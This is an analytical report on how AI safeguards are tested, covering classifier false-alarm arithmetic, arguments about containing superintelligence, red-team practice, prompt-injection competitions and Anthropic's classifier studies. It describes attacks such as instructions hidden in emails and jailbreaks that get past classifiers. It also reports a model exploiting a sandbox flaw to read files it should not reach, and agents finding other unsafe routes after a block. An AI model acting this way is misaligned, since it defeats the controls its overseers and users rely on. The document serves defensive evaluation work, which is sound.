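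This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that testers draw them at random from the cases the safeguard will face, and that nobody has used them to improve the safeguard. Engineers who fix every failure and rerun the test will eventually get a clean result, but it may only show that they have fixed those particular failures.

Attackers look for attacks that work, so their attempts are not a random sample. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts to subvert it. If those attempts had been a random sample of all future attacks, they would have put the success rate below 0.05%. Willison thought they guaranteed nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

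Testers can instead measure how much effort an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no method that worked across requests for less than an estimated $14,000. Such an estimate is more informative about a determined adversary than a failure rate is, but it covers only the attacks that FAR.AI thought to try.

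### Rare harms and false alarms

As harmful requests become rarer, a larger share of a classifier's alarms are false, even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would catch 95 harmful requests and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be genuine. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, they would need about 840 hours to find the 95 harmful requests.

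Half the alarms would be genuine only if the classifier wrongly flagged about one harmless request in 100,000. It would be easier to run a second, more careful check on the flagged requests, as OpenAI's monitoring does. If the second check also catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 90 genuine alarms and 100 false ones remain, which staff could review in two days.

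Common causes may invalidate this result too. The 10,000 harmless requests that reach the second check are the ones the first check rated most like harmful requests. A similar classifier may well flag many more than 1% of them for the same reasons.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies a standard result in statistics to checks on agents' actions. With a fixed body of information, each rate of missed violations has a minimum rate of false blocks that no combination of checks can go below. Extra information can lower this minimum, which is an argument for vetting users as OpenAI does.

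Both the alarm calculation and Ray's limit assume that blocking does not change what comes next, but agents may respond to a block by trying something else. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which models found other unsafe routes after the software had blocked a direct violation. Error rates measured on ordinary requests may also not hold under attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one detector scored 0.93 at separating harmful from harmless requests, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it blocked none of the attackers' requests.

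### The computability argument

All four calculations assume that safeguards are imperfect. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that perfect safeguards are impossible for a sufficiently general AI. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on the "halting problem", which showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

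The proof starts from the assumption that some procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program that cannot itself hurt anyone, we can write a larger program that runs it and then, if it stops, does something harmful. The larger program causes harm if and only if the smaller one stops, so the procedure could be used to solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

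To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that the world could give it any input. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. No procedure can do this in every case. They accept that approximate methods might work with a small error rate, but the rate could never be zero.

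*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), accepts the proof but disputes its importance for AI safety. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still analyse a particular program, and they have proved that a whole operating system meets its specification. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply, and argued that proof methods work only for narrow classes of programs, which would exclude a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change.

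CSER's suggestion fits current agents rather badly on this point, because programming agents are useful for their ability to write and run almost any program. But an engineer can keep all of those programs off the internet without predicting what they will do, by running them in a sandbox without internet access, provided that the sandbox itself works.

### Restricting a particular system

Computer scientists worked out the theory of such restrictions well before the current debate. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and needs no information about what the program is for or what it would do next.

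Such a rule is conservative, since it also stops programs that read a file and then send something harmless. Schneider observed that a stricter rule always enforces a looser one but blocks more acceptable behaviour, and that the extreme case is a rule that forbids everything. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to permit every harmless action. A constraint measure avoids the theorem because an engineer who accepts blocking some harmless actions has an easier problem. A time limit avoids the halting problem in the same way, by stopping some programs that would have finished.

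Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They argue that developers could still build systems from operations they have already proved safe, with a guarantee that each system always stops.

The remaining problem is finding rules that a computer can check and that also prevent the harm people care about. Ray illustrates this with an assistant that handles email and payments. Software can exactly enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total. It can also block all messages after the user withdraws access. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce because it depends on judging whether a message contains personal information, and that judgement will sometimes be wrong. A check that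 acts before each payment also cannot guarantee that a confirmation will eventually follow, because the money has gone by the time anyone knows whether it did.

Strict enforcement of checkable rules need not make an agent less useful. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to write a plan, which software formally verifies against the rules before the agent uses any tool. The software then enforces the rules as the agent works, and when it blocks an action, it uses the plan to guide the agent. In the paper's tests, agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative and never broke a specified rule.

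The guarantee covers only the rules that somebody wrote down. A rule against outgoing attachments would stop the email agent from attaching customer contracts, but not from copying their contents into an ordinary message. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also finds that the most practical monitoring methods give guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead. These methods would not resolve OpenAI's worry about long series of actions that each look acceptable, unless the company could specify the bad outcome in advance, as it can with a spending limit.

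Proof can also show the limits of a safeguard. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that if certain cryptographic puzzles exist, then for some language models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and lacks access to its internals can reliably distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. They acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, so the proof gives no failure rate for the filters on any commercial product. But it rules out a general guarantee that a fast filter will be enough for every model, including one that its operators have reason to distrust. Withholding a permission avoids this weakness because it does not depend on recognising harmful prompts.

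## How red-teamers work and what their exercises found

Any estimate of how well layered safeguards work depends on their failure rates. Red-teamers measure these rates by attacking the safeguards, and they also look for faults that nobody had thought to measure. The organisers' decisions before testing starts strongly affect what red-teamers can find.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose the company wants a red team to attack its email agent before customers start using it. The company first has to choose a threat model. CSET explains why this matters with a bank that hires people to try to break into its vault. The bank may give the testers lockpicks and rope if it worries about burglars, or personnel files if it worries about a con artist who talks an employee into opening the vault. Testers who try to fool an employee while carrying lockpicks will probably make the employee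 suspicious. The vault then stays shut, and the bank wrongly concludes that it is safe from con artists.

The email company could make the same mistake. Its testers might play a departing employee, or an outsider who sends the agent hostile messages. They might also play an ordinary manager with an urgent deadline, to see whether the agent oversteps without any attacker. CSET points out that a tool for tricking an assistant into leaking data does not fully represent the risk that the same assistant will destroy infrastructure on its own. If the company tests only for leaks, it will learn little about whether the agent oversteps when a manager is rushing to meet a deadline.

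The next things to settle are scope (which parts of the system the testers may attack) and access (what they may see). An outsider would not know which classifiers the company uses or what the agent's instructions are. Testers who know these things can find weaknesses faster, but some of their attacks may be out of reach for a real outsider. Withholding the information makes the test more realistic, but the testers may run out of time before they find what a patient criminal would. Generous access is usually the safer choice, since fixing a fault that no one would have exploited does the company little harm.

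The company also has to decide who will do the testing. In CSET's view, organisers' predictions about a model's likely harms influence whom they recruit and what they ask them to try. The testers may then lack the right expertise, or differ from the ordinary users or skilled criminals they are supposed to represent. A good programmer may find a way into the mailbox but miss that the agent will pay a forged invoice, which an accountant would spot at once.

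Testers and the company should agree in advance on what counts as a failure. Anthropic and an outside researcher disagreed about this in 2026, when the researcher claimed to have got past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5. It said the rest contained only general information that was already public and would not meaningfully help anyone cause harm. Agreeing beforehand on whether publicly available information counts as a failure would have settled part of that dispute.

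For the email agent, the definition of failure determines which safeguard the exercise measures. Suppose the agent tries to send a contract to an outsider but can't because it lacks permission. It passes if only messages that leave the company count as failures, but fails if attempts count too. The company should record both results, because the first is evidence about its constraints and the second about the agent's disposition.

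During the testing itself, people try something, look at the response and adjust. They need to keep a full record, including the attempts that failed, so that engineers can reproduce each fault. They then judge how serious it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a document about the model's testing and safety, uses four measures for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards:

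- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they could already do
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

By these measures, a fault that exposes one contract after a week of expert work is far less serious than one that lets any stranger empty any customer's mailbox, even though each would add one to a simple count of failures.

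Engineers then fix the fault, and the testers try again. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models became available again in mid-2026 with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This is good evidence that the company fixed the reported fault, but not that the classifier would stop a new jailbreak.

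A retest should also check how the fix affects legitimate users. Anthropic expected its safeguards for Fable 5.1 to cause fewer false refusals than Fable 5's had at launch, but more than those for Opus 5, another of its models. It accepted the additional refusals because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks and the company wanted a wider safety margin.

### Who does the testing

Developers can use their own staff, hire specialists, work with government institutes, hold public competitions or automate the testing. Large developers generally combine several of these, because each has different weaknesses.

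| Testers | Access | Independence | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Code, safeguards and unreleased models | Low, since the developer employs them | Salaries all year round | Continuous, but staff may share the engineers' blind spots |
| Contracted specialists | Whatever the developer allows | Moderate, since the developer pays and sets the task | Fees for each project | Deep on a few tasks |
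| Government institutes | Sometimes early access, by agreement | High financially, but they often need the developer's cooperation | Public money | Mainly risks to national security and public safety |
| Public competitions | A simulated product, often with helpful background | High among participants, lower among sponsors | Prizes and running costs | Many attackers and models, but only the listed scenarios |
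| Automated testing | Same as its operator's | Same as its operator's | Low for each attempt | Huge numbers of attempts of a limited kind |

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 included most of these. Internally, the company ran an AI attacker that could call the model up to 400 times to attempt a specific cyberattack, and software checked whether the attack had worked. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5.

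The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working attack from the model alone, but they reported 11 possible breaches. Anthropic reviewed these and decided that one was permitted work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy also allowed. In four of those ten, the testers produced a working attack with help from a second, less capable model. Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon.

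The Trajectory Labs result shows why it matters who judges the findings. Anthropic reasonably argues that the weaker model supplied the critical steps. But an attacker cares only about ending up with a working attack, and a safeguard that examines one model's output may cover only part of that attack. Trajectory Labs was independent enough as a contractor to find these cases, but Anthropic decided what they meant. Because Anthropic published the details, readers can at least dispute its interpretation.

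Government institutes have no product to sell, and they can sometimes test a model without its developer's help. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier for attackers to hijack than leading American ones, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need permission. But a US agency is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, so the finding would be more convincing if an institute in another country reproduced it.

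Automated testing is cheap, but the tools have limits. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, 18 of which could run tests directly on a model. Some come with a fixed set of tests, which is convenient, but the tests can't adapt to the model's replies and go out of date unless someone maintains them. Others give testers a framework for writing their own tests, which is more flexible but requires programming skill. A team without programmers may have to accept the threat model a tool's developers had in mind.

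More than half of the tools used an AI model to decide whether an answer counted as a failure. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable those judgements were, and found no tool that explicitly provided for human scoring. An error in the scoring model affects every result, so ten thousand automated tests may be less informative than they appear. Having people check even a few hundred randomly chosen judgements would give some idea of the error rate.

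### Two early exercises: DEF CON and Microsoft

In a public exercise at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models from different developers over two and a half days. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and chose from 21 challenges, which covered security, misinformation, bias and factual errors. The organisers hid the models' names and awarded points for successes. In one well-known case, a student got a model to give 21 as the sum of 9 and 10.

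Participants produced more than 17,000 conversations, far more than any company's own team could have written in a weekend. Many had never tested an AI system, and one of the organisers' aims was to have a wider range of people look for problems. But 50 minutes is too short for a sustained attack, and an arithmetic mistake has little to do with whether a safeguard would stop a determined criminal. The exercise was better at showing how many kinds of error ordinary people could find than at measuring security.

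Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Many of these products were finished applications rather than models. For each operation, the team recorded which system it was testing, who might cause harm, what weakness made the harm possible and what the consequences would be. It did not assume that the person causing the harm was malicious, because an ordinary user can also trigger a failure.

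In January 2025, the team published eight lessons in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. It advised testers to start with what a product can do and where people will use it, and observed that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. Automation had helped the team cover more ground, but people still had to judge unfamiliar harms and decide what was worth testing. The team also warned against treating red-teaming as a benchmark, because it is meant to find new kinds of failure as well as count known ones.

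In one of Microsoft's cases, testers examined an application that used AI to process video and found an out-of-date video component that could have given an attacker access to internal systems. This was an ordinary software vulnerability, which questioning the model would not have uncovered. The report is Microsoft's account of its own work and gives few failure rates, so it is more useful as advice than as a measure of how secure the products were.

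### The prompt-injection competitions

Exercises with agents became much larger in 2025. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives a model instructions that conflict with those of the people it is working for. The attacker may be the user, or may hide the instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Anthropic points out that a single email with hidden instructions, sent to a thousand inboxes, could compromise every agent that follows them.

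The security firm Gray Swan held a competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as an assistant with access to medical records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They could win a share of $171,800 by making agents leak private information, take forbidden actions, produce prohibited content or adopt goals that conflicted with their instructions. An AI system judged each submission first, and government experts handled appeals that needed closer review.

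The participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour. On average, 12.7% of sessions ended in a success. The rate was 5.7% when participants addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material that it read. This is a serious problem for a company that relies on vetting its users, because the attacker may be a stranger who emailed an honest user.

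A success meant that the agent broke its rules in a simulation, so the competition mostly tested the models' dispositions and is weaker evidence about the permissions and approval steps in a real product. If a participant persuaded an agent to make a forbidden payment, a spending limit might still have blocked it. The results are a strong reason to have such limits, since none of the 22 models could reliably enforce its own rules.

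Competitions are also a cheap way to find faults. The prize money was less than $3 per successful attack, excluding staff and computing costs. Many of the successful attacks were probably variations on one another, so the cost of finding each distinct weakness would be higher.

Gray Swan made a benchmark from the best attacks and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models failed in nearly all the settings within 10 to 100 attempts. The *Second Key Update*, by Bengio and colleagues, cites the competition's 60,000 successful attacks. It separately puts the success rate at about half within ten attempts, based on AI developers' reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. That rate had been falling slightly, and those models are now well behind the best available.

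### What later rounds found

Gray Swan held the next large competition in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results. This competition was harder to win because participants could use only hidden instructions, and in nearly all the scenarios the agent's final answer to the user also had to show no sign that anything had gone wrong. Hiding the attack from the user in this way is a realistic requirement, because few users read the long record of an agent's actions.

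Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, and again every model was compromised at least once. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not consistently more secure, so a customer cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest one to give access to a mailbox.

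The attackers could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger who emails a company's agent would normally have neither advantage. But each attack had to work within a single turn, so the attackers could not respond to what the agent did and gradually lead it further astray. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That seems right, but the limit should not be extended to longer attacks.

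A few skilled people accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. The number of successes for each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. A longer competition would probably have produced many more successes, but these might not have revealed new weaknesses.

According to CAISI, attacks that worked on the more secure models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Defenders can therefore learn most from the attacks that beat the most secure model. An attacker who concentrates on that model may also be able to break the others with little extra effort. This gives a company that backs up one model with another one more reason to expect that both could fail together.

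Gray Swan has since held competitions much more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan turns the attacks that work across many models into a benchmark, which had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios by September. Anthropic's results for its own models were much better than the figures from 2025:

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
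|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Anthropic's models have a large lead. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most of the others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Agents have become harder to hijack with known attacks since early 2025, although the exact rates are not comparable across tests.

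The benchmark keeps changing, though, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that a model has become less secure. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 in July, less than half the September figure for the same model. Between the two, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and started to include the effect of its classifiers, which can pass a request to an older model.

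Anthropic leaves models that were targets in recent competitions out of its published scores, because participants had tailored their attacks to them. This removes one unfair comparison, but the remaining scores come from models that the attackers had not yet had a chance to study. Those scores probably overstate how well a new model will resist attackers who have studied it for a few months.

A test with a more persistent attacker produced much worse results. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40. On the programming part of the fixed benchmark, Fable 5.1 had failed only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Opus 5 had done worse than Fable 5.1 on the full benchmark but did better here, with the attacker succeeding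 in 27 scenarios. A company that compared the two models only on the benchmark might choose the wrong one for its programmers.

This second test also measured the effect of Anthropic's classifiers, which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. Switching them on cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 9.3% to 2.1%. A persistent attacker still succeeded in 18 scenarios, almost half the total, down from 31 without the classifiers. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact situation they will face, and that they risk detection if they keep trying. Both points are fair, though the second holds only if someone is monitoring for repeated attempts.

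Gray Swan's latest public challenge is closer to real use. Over three weeks, participants compete for large prizes by attacking production versions of the software that runs agents. The company behind Beam, one of several developers sponsoring the challenge, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

### How organisations shape the work

Published results rarely show how much freedom the testers had. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Some worked for technology companies or outside contractors, and others for universities or government projects. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews typically lasted about 45 minutes.

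Eleven testers described testing that began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes started just before release. By then, a serious finding may mean expensive changes and a missed deadline, so managers have a reason not to want one. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team managed to pause the sensors of a weather-prediction system. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks, and the defenders had no way to fix the underlying flaw.

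Predefined lists of harms narrowed the work further. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the chatbot would produce them. On a social media company's team of four, each person had assigned keywords to monitor, and the group discussed nothing else. Such lists make it easy to demonstrate compliance, but they do not help anyone find unanticipated harms, which is a large part of a red team's job.

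An engineer at an online retailer said that regulators were unlikely to single out the company, so it aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry. This would avoid regulators' attention without putting off customers. Red-teaming at such a company could meet every formal requirement and still have almost no effect on the product.

Red-teamers may also be too junior to make anyone fix the faults they find. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Many red-teamers had to read or watch disturbing material, usually without formal psychological support. One interviewee described how managers had gradually moved the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography from men to women, who they thought were less likely to quit.

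Working closely with the defenders also made testers less inventive. Those who knew how the engineers had trained a model tended to look for faults where that knowledge led them to expect problems. Internal teams have the best access, but that access can lead them to repeat the engineers' assumptions.

Few interviewees thought automation would solve these problems. Eleven of the 15 in the main part of the study had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on existing ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The tools have probably improved since then, and Gray Swan's automated attacker is far more capable than any tool these testers described.

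A small group recruited online and through personal contacts cannot show how common any of this is, and the long lists of banned terms partly reflect Chinese regulation. But late testing and pressure to release on time also occur outside China. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red-teaming early in development, when changes are cheaper, and studying the people who will use the product. Starting early should also reduce the pressure on testers, because managers worry less about a bad result when the release is months away.

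### Are the tests too narrow?

Most red-teamers test one model at a time, and critics think this misses a great deal. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the purpose of red-teaming is to question a plan before people commit to it, which testing a finished system fails to do. They want red teams involved in seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. In the first, the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They also complain that most AI experts ignore insiders, such as the email company's departing employee, and that most testing is in English.

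CSET's more technical version of the criticism is that testing a model alone will not reveal faults in an application's connections to other services, such as a search engine or a weather service. The danger from a model that helps hackers also depends on the network they attack, which the test does not include.

Microsoft's faulty video component was one fault outside the model, and another was in a constraint measure. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, a partner saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. A test that only asked the model questions could not have revealed the flaw, because it would not have involved a sandbox.

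Defenders of narrow tests can reply that such tests find faults someone can fix. If a tester shows that a certain kind of message gets past a classifier, engineers can reproduce the problem, retrain the classifier and measure the improvement, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models for the same purpose. A finding that a company rewards speed over caution may be more important, but engineers can't correct it, and the managers who could may be the ones who commissioned the test. CSET also accepts that testers have limited time, which makes a single model a sensible target for many exercises.

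This is a good reason to run narrow tests, but not to rely on them alone. A company can run them automatically whenever it changes a model or a classifier. It needs a broader exercise whenever it gives an agent new access, because the weak point may be a permission or a connection that no one has tested. A company does harm when it runs only narrow tests and tells its customers that it has red-teamed the product.

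Organisers usually give testers a list of things a model must not do, but such a list can never be complete. To make broader tests more manageable, CSET suggests restricting the system to a short list of permitted actions and asking testers to make it do anything else. The email agent, for example, might be allowed to read one mailbox, reply to existing customers and send payment reminders. Any other action would count as a failure, so the testers would not have to predict every kind of theft or mistake.

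## Controlled tests of safeguards

Testers can measure how much protection a safeguard gives by running the same attacks with it on and with it off. They can also send the same requests to many models. This comparison is more useful to someone choosing between products, but the results are harder to interpret because the products differ in several ways at once.

### Anthropic's classifier study

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a Claude model with and without two classifiers, one to screen requests and one to screen replies. To train the classifiers, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language, and had a language model generate examples of what the rules allow and forbid. For instance, the rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The reply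 classifier updated its score as the model wrote, so it could cut a reply off partway through.

Anthropic generated 10,000 attack prompts, including many of the most effective attacks at the time, and tested them on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers.

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals on real users' traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
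| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

Claude's own refusal training stopped 14% of these attacks, and the classifiers stopped about 95% of the rest. Both conditions used the same model, so the difference must come from the classifiers. They also added 38 refusals per 10,000 requests and made the model cost nearly a quarter more to run.

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. They could win up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to have done so, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

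The prototype refused far more harmless requests than the version in the table. Anthropic had therefore shown strong resistance to human attackers in one system and a low rate of false refusals in another. The company has since acknowledged that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, turned up one "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on most questions in a field.

### The 2026 classifiers

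Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, aimed to make the classifiers use less compute and harder to bypass. They replaced the original pair with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the request that led to it. This took 50% more compute, so they added a smaller classifier to decide which exchanges to pass on to the larger one. In the final version, a probe does the first check. It is a simple calculation on numbers that the model has already produced internally, so it needs almost no extra compute.

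The researchers counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
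| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and easy to verify. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run one of its larger models, compared with 23.7% a year earlier.

The evidence for better security is weaker because the rates are based on very few weaknesses. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts on the original design, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If the final system were no better than the original, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. That seems right, since Claude stopped few attacks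 without them in 2025.

Anthropic reported that refusals had fallen by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt version of the original design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic, the fall is about a third.

No participant in the bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. But expert testers outside the bounty found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a good deal of effort. Whether a bounty finds universal jailbreaks therefore depends heavily on who takes part.

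Combining safeguards helps less when they fail on the same attacks. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores had less in common with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores had with each other. The probe and a classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of classifiers that needed more compute.

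Attacks that get past a classifier may make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Testers who count successful attacks without grading the answers will miss this loss of quality.

Anthropic has since used its classifiers more cautiously on stronger models. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that users would still get an answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and these safeguards also cover cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*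 that by August the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

### The same requests for many models

Anthropic's experiments concern only its own products. Three sets of results from late 2026 cover several developers.

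Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes tests of 54 models against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Some of the attacks are single messages and others are whole conversations. The score is the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards within one attempt, so lower is better. These are three of the entries from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
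|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A patient attacker would do better than these figures suggest, since even a 1.4% chance rises to about half over 50 independent attempts.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a September test in which Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and testing, gave six models 1,849 prompts written by people. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 ways of trying to get a model to cooperate. An AI judge recorded a violation if a reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model produced them on less than 16%, and the two best on less than 1%.

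Each prompt in Scale's test was a single message. Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. They also recommend testing models as programming agents that write and run code. The test's percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a criminal could do with an agent over several hours.

The newest comparison is the Safety Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index covers 56 models and combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. The index includes only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the correct response, and privacy, where the answer depends heavily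 on context.

Gray Swan and Scale both sell testing services, so they have an interest in the results. Alarming results help them sell tests, but their customers include developers, who would prefer reassuring ones. Both companies also supported the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published with its index, so the three comparisons are not entirely independent. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training on them, but this means outsiders have to trust its judgement about which questions are dangerous.

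*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from FAR.AI, also reports very large differences between models. FAR.AI's testers could not break the two strongest of four models for less than about $14,000. They estimated that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same conditions would cost an attacker less than $300, and only $24 in Grok's weakest area.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models tend to do badly in these comparisons, partly because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifiers, account checks and monitoring that its developer might use. Artificial Analysis tests models under the conditions a determined attacker would face, so it accesses closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models on local machines with no safety classifiers.

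Attacking an open model and a closed product is a fair test of what an attacker can get from each, but it is weak evidence of which developer trained its model better. Suppose both models have had the same refusal training, and 40% of attacks succeed against each. If the closed model's developer adds a classifier that blocks 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, only 2% of attacks on its product succeed. That is one-twentieth of the open model's rate, even though the two models are equally likely to comply. Testing the closed model with its classifier off would show this, but normally only its developer can arrange such a test.

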